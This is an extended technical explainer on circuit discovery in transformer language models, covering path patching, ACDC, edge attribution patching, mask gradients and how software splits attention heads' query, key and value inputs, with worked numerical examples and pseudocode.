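Wang and colleagues used path patching to build a hypothesis, since they had no complete one to test. They worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. Patching from each head to the final residual stream revealed three heads that copy the right name to the output and two that lower its logit. Patching into the queries of the copying heads revealed four more, which steer the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. The values of these four depend on heads that detect the repetition.

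The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. To evaluate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other attention heads with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

The results of such experiments depend on the replacement values, as a smaller study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with a somewhat larger number, often a round one. To find the heads that use the first number, they replaced the output of one head at a time with each of three alternatives: its output on a prompt containing a different number, its output after adding random noise to the number, and zeros.

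They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ and is zero only when they are the same:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Using a different number identified fewer heads than using noise did. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 account for part of the difference. Without intervention, GPT-2 small assigns a probability of 88.1% to a number coming next.

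| Heads changed | Chance of a number next, with noise | Chance of a number next, with a different number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All 144 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

These two heads probably help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise destroys that information, while a different number preserves it. Zeros have a similar drawback to noise, because zeroing a head that never outputs zero in normal use can push later heads into states they rarely or never enter. The experiment cannot establish which result is more accurate, because there is no independent record of the true mechanism. But the methods suit different questions, and a researcher who wants to know which heads use the number's size should replace it with another number.

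A few heads produce most of the effect. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patched every head except 9.1 and 8.8, the model kept 72.8% of the effect, and it kept 98.0% when they left eight heads unpatched.

### Sufficient but incomplete

Those eight heads are enough to preserve the behaviour, but other heads may also contribute to it, as in the earlier example of a majority vote. In a more realistic version from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, several rough rules that usually agree feed into a function that levels off at both ends, such as a sigmoid. A subset with most of the weight pushes the function close to its limit, so adding the remaining rules barely improves the score.

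Wang and colleagues met this problem in GPT-2 small. When they disabled all three copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They also devised a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$ and compares the resulting average logit differences $F$:

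$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit is complete, this gap should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for the largest gap, adding one head at a time, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out components that can do much of the task.

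A good faithfulness score did not guarantee that a circuit was complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. But the smaller circuit was clearly less complete, because removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to expose large gaps between it and the full model.

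In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a search to find one set of edges in GPT-2 that performs the same task, and then another that avoids the first. The two sets have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, but each ranks the right name above the wrong one every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for a task, all present in normal operation.

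Their experiment more firmly supports a weaker claim, that showing a set of edges can do a task alone does not establish that the model normally does it that way. The experiment sets every other edge to zero, which changes the model far more than using corrupted values does, and it requires only the right ranking, not the right logit difference. Removing the first set from the full model also lowers accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 93% of the second set's edges remain. So the second set either depends on the few edges it shares with the first or works only when the other edges are set to zero.

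A circuit is also specific to the prompts used to find it. Wang and colleagues used their explanation of the circuit to write sentences that should confuse the model because the correct name also appears twice. One adds a sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John giving the milk. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. The explanation let the researchers predict this weakness, but some of the circuit's heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

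Even within one set of prompts, the model may use more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises existing search methods for returning a single circuit per dataset without checking whether the model processes all the examples the same way.

### Testing every edge

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which connections to test next. Conmy and colleagues automated this step with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC. It needs clean and corrupted prompts, a graph of the model and a threshold $\tau$, and it works from the output back to the input:

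1. Start with the full graph as the current circuit $H$.
2. Take the node nearest the output that has not yet had its turn, and choose one of its incoming edges $e$.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts with corrupted values on $e$ and on every edge removed so far.
4. Remove $e$ permanently if this makes the predictions only slightly worse, and otherwise restore it. With $G$ for the full model, the condition for removal is

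$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

ACDC keeps removed edges corrupted while it tests the remaining ones. This helps in the OR case described earlier, where either of two edges is enough to produce the answer. Once ACDC removes the first edge, the second becomes necessary, so ACDC keeps it. But the resulting circuit contains only one of the two edges, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy transformer built to contain such a pair.

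One of Conmy and colleagues' main examples is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a year later than 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to a circuit that other researchers had already found by hand, and they include all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them.

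On the task with two names, one run of ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. It missed the two heads that make the right answer less likely. A run with a lower threshold kept 443 edges and found those two heads, along with several that the manual study had not reported. There is no independent way to tell whether ACDC was wrong to include the extra heads or the manual study missed them.

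ACDC tests each edge once, and each test takes a forward pass over the prompts. The number of passes therefore grows linearly with the number of edges, and roughly with the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) loosely says that it grows "exponentially with the number of nodes", but exponential growth applies to the number of paths as depth increases.

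Quadratic growth still requires a lot of computation. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers with 25 heads each. Its graph has 1,250 nodes, about eight times as many as GPT-2 small. Counted in the same way as before, it has about 2.2 million edges, or 69 times as many. Each pass also takes about 13 times as much computation, since the model has 1.5 billion parameters instead of 117 million.

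Conmy and colleagues' run on the two-name task took eight minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU, with a simplified graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Larger experiments sometimes took several hours. Syed and colleagues wanted to compare their method with exact patching of every edge, but this required too much compute for GPT-2 small, so they did it only for a four-layer model.

### Patching many edges in one pass

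Each individual test can at least be fast if the software uses the shortcut from the previous section, adding the difference between a source's two outputs to the sum that the endpoint takes as input. An obvious alternative, attaching separate code to every edge under test, slows down as the number of patched edges grows.

The software first runs the corrupted prompt and stores the output of every source. During the clean run, it also stores each source's current output as the model computes it. On reaching an endpoint $v$, it adds the differences for whichever edges the researcher wants to patch:

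$$x_v = \sum_{u} \mathrm{out}_u + \sum_{u} m_{uv}\left(\mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}} - \mathrm{out}_u\right)$$

The number $m_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is patched and 0 otherwise. Each endpoint has a mask, which is a list of these numbers with one entry for each earlier source. In the two-layer network from the previous section, $f_1$ normally receives 3. Setting its mask entry for $f_0$ to 1 adds $0 - 2$, so $f_1$ receives 1. Setting the entry for the input to 1 as well adds $0 - 1$, so $f_1$ receives 0. Both values match the earlier results.

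One forward pass can patch any set of edges exactly. A graphics processor can handle all of an endpoint's sources in a single operation, but storing their outputs takes a lot of memory. GPT-2 small has 157 sources, each with an output of 768 numbers at every token position. At four bytes per number, the corrupted outputs for 50 prompts of 20 tokens take up nearly half a gigabyte, and the current outputs take up as much again.

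Masks reduce the compute needed to evaluate a finished circuit, since one pass can corrupt all the edges outside it. Gradient descent can also search for a circuit by adjusting the mask. Chen and colleagues found their two sets of edges this way, using zeros in place of corrupted values. Even with masks, a search like ACDC needs a separate pass for each edge, because each decision depends on the previous one.

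### Cheaper searches and whole paths

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the compute needed for each pass by running ACDC with less precise arithmetic. Storing everything in 8 bits instead of 32 fails because the effect of a single edge is often smaller than the rounding error, so *PAHQ* keeps the attention head under test at 32 bits and reduces the other heads to 8.

On the two-name task, this cut the time for GPT-2 from 99 minutes to 21. Agreement between the selected edges and the manual circuit fell only from 0.98 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Plain 8-bit arithmetic scored 0.53. But the number of passes stays the same. If the time grew in proportion to both edges and parameters, the faster search would still need almost two weeks for GPT-2 XL.

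Another approach is to test fewer components. To save computation, *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close brackets, limited exact patching to attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit. It had first tried faster approximations, but the resulting circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour well enough.

*APP* introduces Accelerated Path Patching, which goes further by discarding many heads before any patching begins. It borrows a technique from model compression that scores each head from its weights and activations. Ordinary compression tends to remove heads that matter only for a particular task, so the method computes a second score from the difference between a head's activations on clean and corrupted prompts. It keeps every head that does well on either score, and path patching then searches among the remaining heads.

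Across five tasks and four models with up to 7 billion parameters, this first step removed 56% of the heads on average, leaving about a fifth of the pairs of heads. The whole procedure took 60% to 93% less time than path patching on the full model.

The circuits were somewhat worse, preserving about 70% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76% for the full search. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, the shortcut found 18 of the 21 heads that the full search had selected, plus one other. In GPT-2 large it found only 92 of 193, and the circuit's performance dropped from 93% to 68%. The shortcut is faster, but it never reconsiders heads discarded in the first step, so it may miss part of the mechanism.

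Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, return to whole paths. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, follows a change along one path and recomputes only the nodes on it. If a node $b$ normally receives $x_b$, and the previous node on the path changes its output by $\Delta_a$, then the change that $b$ passes on is

$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

In the three-layer network from the previous section, this isolates the path because the change in $f_0$ reaches only $f_1$, and the resulting change in $f_1$ reaches only $f_2$. Corrupting the input to $f_0$ changes its output by −2. Since $f_1$ normally receives 3, its output changes by $(3 - 2)^2 - 3^2 = -8$. The last layer, $f_2$, normally receives 12, so its output changes by $2(12 - 8) - 24 = -16$. Adding only this last change to the network's normal output of 36 gives 20, the exact result for the path.

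There are too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output and extends a partial path backwards only while its effect exceeds a threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when two paths share an ending but have opposite effects, because the shared part may then seem unimportant.

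With a low threshold, the method recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered it in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits on how well they perform a task (higher is better) and how far they depart from the full model (lower is better). On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.24 and 0.02, almost the same as exact patching of single edges (2.30 and 0.02). On Qwen2.5, a newer model with more layers, it scored 0.35 and 0.57, compared with 1.21 and 0.49 for single-edge patching and 0.28 and 0.72 for a random circuit.

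The benchmark ranks edges, so Brunello and colleagues had to add up the scores of all the paths through each edge, which discards the information that distinguishes their method. They attribute the poor result on Qwen2.5 to the search finding too few edges. Lowering the threshold would find more edges, but the number of paths to test, and therefore the computation required, grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

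## Scoring every edge with one backward pass

Every search described so far runs the model again for each edge or path it tests. Attribution patching instead estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the change the patch would make to an activation by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. Nanda introduced the technique for nodes and extended it to edges in a 2023 essay. Later that year, Syed and colleagues named the edge version edge attribution patching (EAP) and tested it for finding circuits.

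### A patch as a step along a slope

Let $a$ be the value of some activation on the clean prompt, such as a head's output, and $a^{\text{corr}}$ its value on the corrupted prompt. Treat the metric as a function $m(a)$ of that activation alone, with everything after it free to respond. A Taylor expansion writes the patched metric as

$$m(a^{\text{corr}}) = m(a) + (a^{\text{corr}} - a)^\top \nabla m(a) + \text{terms in higher powers of the change}$$

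Attribution patching drops the higher terms. For a node $u$, this leaves the estimate

$$\hat\Delta_u = (\mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}} - \mathrm{out}_u)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{out}_u}$$

which is a dot product: multiply each entry's change by its slope and add up the results. If a patch would raise one entry by 0.2, where the slope is 3, and lower another by 0.1, where the slope is 1, the estimated effect is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$.

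Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the slopes, however many nodes there are. Nanda calculates that for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, while the estimate takes about as much computation as four forward passes, a 30,000-fold speedup. The gap widens for smaller components and larger models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, on a 1,024-token prompt.

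The expansion is older than its use in patching. Kramár and colleagues credit it to papers from 2016 and 2017 as well as to Nanda. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that another 2017 method scores input words in almost the same way. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and a baseline embedding.

Nanda patches into the corrupted run and takes the gradient there, while Syed and colleagues take it on the clean run. Both choices are valid, but they estimate the results of different experiments, and the slopes can differ greatly. In the two-layer network used earlier, where $f_1$ squares its input, the slope of $f_1$ is 6 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The formulas below use the clean run.

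### One gradient for all the edges into an endpoint

To score an edge, treat the vector it carries as an activation in its own right. Write $e_{uv}$ for the vector that travels from source $u$ to endpoint $v$. In an ordinary run it equals $\mathrm{out}_u$, but it has to be a separate variable, because an edge patch changes what $v$ receives and leaves the source's other readers alone. The Taylor estimate is then $(\mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}} - \mathrm{out}_u)^\top\, \partial m / \partial e_{uv}$, which seems to call for 32,491 separate gradients in GPT-2 small. In fact one gradient per endpoint is enough:

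1. An endpoint reads the sum of its incoming edges, $x_v = \sum_u e_{uv}$.
2. Adding a small vector to any one edge adds exactly that vector to the sum. The derivative $\partial x_v / \partial e_{uv}$ is therefore the identity matrix, whichever source the edge comes from.
3. The vector on an edge can affect the metric only through the endpoint that reads it.
4. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_{uv}} = \left(\frac{\partial x_v}{\partial e_{uv}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} = g_v$$

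The source $u$ has dropped out. All the edges into $v$ share the endpoint gradient $g_v$, and a single backward pass computes $g_v$ for every endpoint in the model. The EAP score of an edge is

$$\hat\Delta_{uv} = (\mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}} - \mathrm{out}_u)^\top g_v$$

Syed and colleagues make the same argument for the edge from a first-layer head to the query of a second-layer head. Hanna and colleagues write the formula with a loss instead of the metric, which reverses the sign.

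The first factor in the score measures how much the source's output differs between the prompts, and the second measures how strongly the metric responds to what the endpoint reads. An edge can score zero even when both vectors are long, if they are at right angles, because the source then changes a part of the stream to which this endpoint is insensitive. The score also includes everything that happens after $v$, since the backward pass reaches $v$ through all its readers. It therefore estimates the effect of an edge patch and does not isolate any one path beyond the endpoint.

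### Scores for the two-layer network

These quantities are easy to check in the earlier network, $G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$ with $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(y) = y^2$. Corrupting the input from 1 to 0 changes the output of $f_0$ by −2 and the output of $f_1$ by −9.

The network's output is a plain sum, so the gradient at that endpoint is 1. $f_1$ squares its input, which is 3, so the gradient at that input is $2 \times 3 = 6$. The output of $f_0$ affects the final sum both through $f_1$ and directly, so the gradient there is $6 + 1 = 7$. Since $f_0$ doubles its input, the gradient at its input is $2 \times 7 = 14$.

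| Edge | Change in source | Endpoint gradient | Score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input → $f_0$ | −1 | 14 | −14 | −10 |
| Input → $f_1$ | −1 | 6 | −6 | −5 |
| Input → output | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $f_0 \to f_1$ | −2 | 6 | −12 | −8 |
| $f_0 \to$ output | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| $f_1 \to$ output | −9 | 1 | −9 | −9 |

The three edges into the output have exact scores, because nothing nonlinear follows them. The other scores are too large, because the slope of the square falls as its input shrinks. These errors also change the ranking, so $f_0 \to f_1$ scores higher than $f_1 \to$ output although its true effect is smaller. Nanda expected the approximation to suit edges because a single edge makes only a small difference to its endpoint's input. This example is unfavourable because $f_0$ supplies two thirds of the input to $f_1$.

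Scores add up in a way that exact effects do not. The gradient at a source's output is the sum of the gradients at all the endpoints that read it:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{out}_u} = \sum_{v \text{ after } u} g_v \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \hat\Delta_u = \sum_{v \text{ after } u} \hat\Delta_{uv}$$

For $f_0$, the edge scores −12 and −2 add up to its node score, $-2 \times 7 = -14$. The exact effect of patching the node is −10. For a head in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, the sum covers edges to 113 later endpoints. Patching the node combines the contributions of all these edges, while EAP splits the node's estimated effect among them.

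The scores of edges into the same endpoint also add up. The edges into $f_1$ score −6 and −12, and their sum, −18, equals the total change in $f_1$'s input (−3) times the gradient (6). Nanda uses the same property to divide scores more finely. A head's score is the sum of its scores at each token position, and an MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, so a researcher can get these finer scores without another backward pass.

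Adding the scores of nodes in different layers counts some effects twice, because the earlier node's score already includes its effect through the later one. Also, effects add in the linear approximation but not necessarily in the network itself. For example, patching both edges into $f_1$ together changes the output by −9, half the sum of their scores.

### A separate copy of the stream for each endpoint

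A common mistake in applying the formula is to use the gradient of the residual stream at the point where $v$ reads it. Code usually stores the stream there as a single array, which feeds the components of the next layer and, through the continuing stream, all later components. A backward pass adds up the gradients from all of them, not just $v$.

In the two-layer network, the array holds $f_0(x) + x = 3$. Both $f_1$ and the output read it, so its gradient is $6 + 1 = 7$. Multiplying the change in $f_0$ by 7 gives the score of the whole node, $-14$. If we used this as the score of the edge $f_0 \to f_1$, it would also include the direct effect of $f_0$ on the output.

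The mistake has worse consequences in a transformer. The 36 query, key and value inputs of a GPT-2 small attention layer all read the same array, so a source gets the same score on all 36 edges. The scores therefore contain no information about which head uses a source or through which input, which is the reason for scoring edges. They can still look plausible, because sources that matter overall score highly.

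Nanda's remedy is to imagine copying the stream just before $v$, so that $v$ reads the copy and everything else reads the original. This changes no values in the forward pass, but the backward pass computes a separate gradient for the copy, and only $v$ contributes to it. In the example, let $c$ be a copy of $f_0(x) + x$ that only $f_1$ reads. The network becomes $f_1(c) + f_0(x) + x$, and its slope with respect to $c$ is 6. An attention head needs three such copies to separate its query, key and value gradients. For an MLP layer, a shortcut is to subtract the stream's gradient just after the layer from its gradient just before, which here gives $7 - 1 = 6$.

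The derivation requires a stream that components add to, but not attention. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied EAP to a language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. Its 48 layers, the embedding and the output make 1,225 edges. Their code clones the stream when it patches one layer's input, because changing the original would alter what later layers read. They compute the gradients in a run with every edge patched, which reproduces the corrupted run, so in effect they use Nanda's choice of gradient.

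### Where to measure, and with what metric

The endpoint has to be the stream before layer normalisation, because the second step of the derivation requires a plain sum. As in an exact edge patch, normalisation counts as part of $v$, and the backward pass carries the gradient back through it. Nanda's original code approximated this gradient by working backwards from the gradients of the queries, keys and values and treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.

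The source's output has to be the vector that the model adds to the residual stream. For a head in GPT-2 small, this is the 768 numbers that come out of $W_O$, not the 64 that go in. If a model normalises a layer's output before adding it, the source's output is the normalised version. Biases and other constants are the same in both runs, so they cancel in the subtraction. The subtraction is done position by position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions.

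Some metrics do not work with this method, including ACDC's usual one, the KL divergence from the full model's ordinary predictions. On an unpatched clean run, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

### All the scores in one matrix product

GPT-2 small has 157 sources and 445 endpoints (three for each head, one for each MLP layer, and the output). For $B$ pairs of prompts with $T$ tokens each, the source differences form an array of shape $[157, B, T, 768]$ and the endpoint gradients one of shape $[445, B, T, 768]$. Flattening the last three dimensions turns both into matrices. Multiplying the first by the transpose of the second gives a $157 \times 445$ table of scores:

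```
run the model on the corrupted prompts
    save corr[u] for every source u
run the model on the clean prompts, with a copy of the stream per endpoint
    save clean[u] for every source u
metric = average logit difference over the prompts
run a backward pass from metric
    save grad[v], the gradient at endpoint v's own copy

delta  = stack(corr[u] - clean[u])              # [157, B, T, 768]
grad   = stack(grad[v])                         # [445, B, T, 768]
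scores = einsum("ubtd, vbtd -> uv", delta, grad)  # [157, 445]
scores = scores * later                         # later[u, v] = 1 if v comes after u
```

The `einsum` line multiplies matching entries and sums them over prompts, positions and the width of the stream. Because the metric is already an average over prompts, the sum is the average score for each pair. Keeping `t` in the output would give a separate score for each position, as in the positional version of EAP that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used.

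The last line is necessary because only 32,491 of the table's 69,865 pairs are edges. In the rest, the endpoint comes before the source or runs in parallel with it, but the product still gives them a value. The two-layer network has no connection from $f_1$ to $f_0$, yet multiplying the change in $f_1$ by the gradient at the input to $f_0$ gives $-9 \times 14 = -126$, by far the largest magnitude in the table. Syed, Rager and Conmy's code repository *edge attribution patching* (2023) compares layer numbers and skips pairs in the wrong order.

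The method requires two forward passes, one backward pass and a matrix product, which the usual summary of its compute leaves out. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or 117 million in GPT-2 small. The product takes $157 \times 445 \times 768$, or about 54 million, so it adds roughly half a forward pass. Its share grows with the model because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of nodes. In GPT-2 XL, the product takes about 7.3 billion multiplications per token, equivalent to five forward passes. The whole method then takes the equivalent of about nine forward passes, compared with 2.2 million for an exact test of every edge.

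Memory can be a tighter limit. With 50 prompts of 20 tokens, the endpoint gradients for GPT-2 small take up about 1.4 gigabytes, nearly three times as much as the source differences. The code can avoid storing these gradients by computing the source differences before the backward pass, then multiplying each gradient by those differences as soon as it is available and discarding the gradient.

### The slope of a mask

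The same scores can come from the masks that software uses for exact edge patching, where an entry $m_{uv}$ is 1 for a patched edge and 0 otherwise. Nothing prevents the entry from taking values in between. At 0.5, for example, the edge carries the average of its clean and corrupted vectors. The metric $m$ therefore has a slope with respect to each entry. Raising $m_{uv}$ moves $x_v$ in the direction $\mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}} - \mathrm{out}_u$, so by the chain rule

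$$\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial m_{uv}}\right|_{\text{all masks } 0} = (\mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}} - \mathrm{out}_u)^\top g_v = \hat\Delta_{uv}$$

When every mask is zero, the run is a clean run, so $g_v$ is the same endpoint gradient as before and the slope equals the EAP score.

If the mask entry for the edge $f_0 \to f_1$ is $t$, then $f_1$ receives $3 - 2t$ and the network outputs $(3 - 2t)^2 + 3$. The slope at $t = 0$ is −12, which is the score in the table. Raising $t$ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 12 to 4, which is the exact effect of −8. An EAP score is the rate at which the metric begins to change as an edge moves from its clean value towards its corrupted one.

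This version needs no explicit copies of the stream, because each mask entry affects only one edge. The software that computes gradients also does the subtraction, multiplication and summing. The documentation of auto_circuit, a library for finding circuits, describes both methods. The library's *Edge attribution patching* follows the original code and works through the edges one at a time, while *Mask gradient* differentiates the masks. An automated test confirms that the two give identical scores, and the developers use the mask version in practice because the other is much slower.

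### From scores to a list of edges

EAP ends by sorting the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeping the highest $k$. A negative score means that corrupting the edge should lower the metric, and a positive score means that it should raise it. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, Syed and colleagues found an average score of −0.09 for edges leaving the heads that copy the right name, and +0.31 for edges leaving the heads that make that name less likely. Ranking by absolute value keeps edges of both kinds. The published code subtracts the corrupted output from the clean one, the reverse of the formula in the paper, but this only flips the signs of the scores and doesn't change the ranking.

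When to take the absolute value matters more. Suppose an edge scores +0.4 on half of the prompt pairs and −0.4 on the other half. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each pair's score and then average, which gives 0.4 here. The repository's code sums the scores first, which gives zero, so the edge drops out of the circuit.

Nanda recommends using the scores to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. A researcher can check the highest-scoring candidates with exact patches. This catches false positives with one extra run each, but misses edges that wrongly score near zero. Kramár and colleagues built the check into their procedure for nodes, patching them exactly in descending order of estimated effect. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to filter the edges before a slower method trains a mask on the remaining ones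 by gradient descent. The first cut-off has to be loose enough to keep components that score weakly but work together with others. The paper's example is the group of heads that steer attention away from the repeated name.

### Nanda's map of the two-name task

Nanda tried the edge formula on GPT-2 small with the John and Mary prompts. The resulting heat map covers every pair of heads, with each receiving head split into its query, key and value. Most entries are close to zero. The largest positive and negative ones include some of the main connections that Wang and colleagues had found by exact path patching.

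Three heads illustrate how well the map matches the manual circuit.

| Head | Role in the manual circuit | Strong incoming edges | Strong outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name by induction | None from other heads | Mostly to the heads that steer attention |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | From both induction heads and from 3.0, which detects duplicates, into its value | Into the queries of heads that copy names |
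| 9.9 | Copies the right name to the output | From the steering heads, into its query | Into the queries of later heads, notably those that lower the right name's logit |

These edges form a chain that is the core of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Nanda's method used three passes through the model to recover this chain and identify which of a head's three inputs each edge uses.

Head 5.5 is known to rely on a previous token head, but that connection is missing. The previous token head behaves the same way on both prompts, so its outputs cancel in the subtraction and its edges score zero, however important they are to the mechanism. An exact edge patch with these prompts would miss the connection too.

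The map also contains connections Nanda did not expect. Head 9.9 appears to influence the queries of the heads that work against it. Nanda suggests this could be part of the circuit's backup mechanism. A link between head 5.5 and the query of the other induction head might have a similar explanation. Nanda did not test either idea.

The map is encouraging but limited evidence for the method. Nanda calls the results preliminary, doesn't say how many connections the map recovered or missed, and found the full map hard to read until it showed only heads already known to matter. Someone who didn't already know Wang and colleagues' circuit would have had more difficulty picking out the same chain.

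## How software treats query, key and value inputs

Nanda's map shows head 8.6 feeding into the queries of the heads that copy names. With a single input per head, the map would still have linked 8.6 to those heads, but it would not have shown that 8.6 changes which tokens they attend to. Most code for finding circuits therefore gives each head three endpoints, one each for the query, key and value. This triples the number of edges into heads and requires a separate gradient for each of the three inputs, even though the model reads all three from one array.

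### Where a head looks and what it copies

A source can change a head's attention weights through the query or the key, or it can change what the head copies through the value. Suppose a head reads from two positions, one holding "Mary" and the other "John", and the metric is simply what the head copies:

$$m = A\,v_{\text{Mary}} + (1 - A)\,v_{\text{John}}$$

On the clean prompt, let the attention weight $A$ be 0.75 and the two values be 4 and −4, so $m = 2$. Corrupting an earlier source lowers this head's attention score for "Mary" by 1 through the query and raises $v_{\text{Mary}}$ from 4 to 6 through the value.

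With only two positions, the slope of $A$ with respect to that score is $A(1-A) = 0.1875$. Moving all the attention from "John" to "Mary" would add 8 to the metric, so the metric's slope with respect to the score is $8 \times 0.1875 = 1.5$.

| Patched input | EAP score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | −1.5 | −1.80 |
| Value only | +1.5 | +1.50 |
| One merged input | 0 | −0.75 |

The gradient at a merged input is the sum of the gradients at the query, key and value inputs, so the merged score is the sum of their three scores. Here the scores cancel, so a method that ranks edges by absolute score would discard a source that affects the head strongly in two ways. A researcher can add separate scores later but cannot recover them from the merged score. Exact effects do not add in this way (−1.80 and +1.50 sum to −0.30), because the attention weight multiplies the value.

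### Counting the edges

In GPT-2 small, a head in layer $\ell$ (counting from zero) has $1 + 13\ell$ sources. The model has twelve layers of twelve heads, so there are 10,440 source-head pairs in total.

| Edges into | One input per head | Separate query, key and value |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 10,440 | 31,320 |
| MLP layers | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 32,491 |

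A search that tests every edge exactly therefore needs 2.8 times as many runs when it separates the query, key and value inputs. EAP needs no extra runs, but its table of scores grows from 157 columns to 445.

Published edge counts also depend on what a program calls an edge. ACDC, the search that tests edges one at a time, represents a head's query with two nodes. One is the sum that arrives at the query endpoint, and the other is the query vector that the head computes from it. Keys and values work the same way. The code then distinguishes three types of edge:

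- An addition edge runs from a source to the sum at an endpoint. All 32,491 edges in the table are of this type.
- A direct-computation edge runs from that sum to the query, key or value computed from it.
- A placeholder edge joins the query, key and value to the head's output, or an MLP layer's input to its output. It keeps the graph connected, and ACDC includes it without testing it.

Syed and colleagues discuss the first two types when they explain why EAP needs only one backward pass. All the addition edges into an endpoint share its gradient, as the previous section derived. A direct-computation edge is simpler still because it has only one source. It carries the whole sum $x_v$, and the backward pass already computes the gradient there. Its score is

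$$(x_v^{\text{corr}} - x_v)^\top g_v$$

which equals the total score of the addition edges into that endpoint. The extra edge therefore adds neither a gradient to compute nor any information about which sources matter.

GPT-2 small has 432 direct-computation edges, one for each attention head's query, key and value, and including them brings the edge count to 32,923. The auto_circuit library leaves out both direct-computation and placeholder edges, although its graph describes the same computation. A program that treats the token and position embeddings as two sources adds one edge per endpoint, or 445 edges. Because these conventions differ, a smaller circuit in one paper than in another does not necessarily mean that its method found a smaller mechanism.

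### Giving each head its own copies

Copying the residual stream, as Nanda described, is one way to get a separate gradient for each endpoint. TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and editing the activations inside a language model, can make these copies automatically. The reference page for its original model class, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists three relevant switches. `set_use_split_qkv_input` gives every head its own query, key and value inputs, `set_use_hook_mlp_in` exposes the input to each MLP layer, and `set_use_attn_result` computes what each head adds to the stream before summing the heads.

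All three are off by default to save memory, according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformerConfig*. With split inputs, each attention layer in GPT-2 small holds 36 copies of a 768-number vector at every token. Across twelve layers, this takes about 1.3 megabytes per token at four bytes per number. For the earlier example of 50 prompts of 20 tokens, the copies take up 1.3 gigabytes, plus the memory for their gradients. Separate head outputs add another 768 numbers per head.

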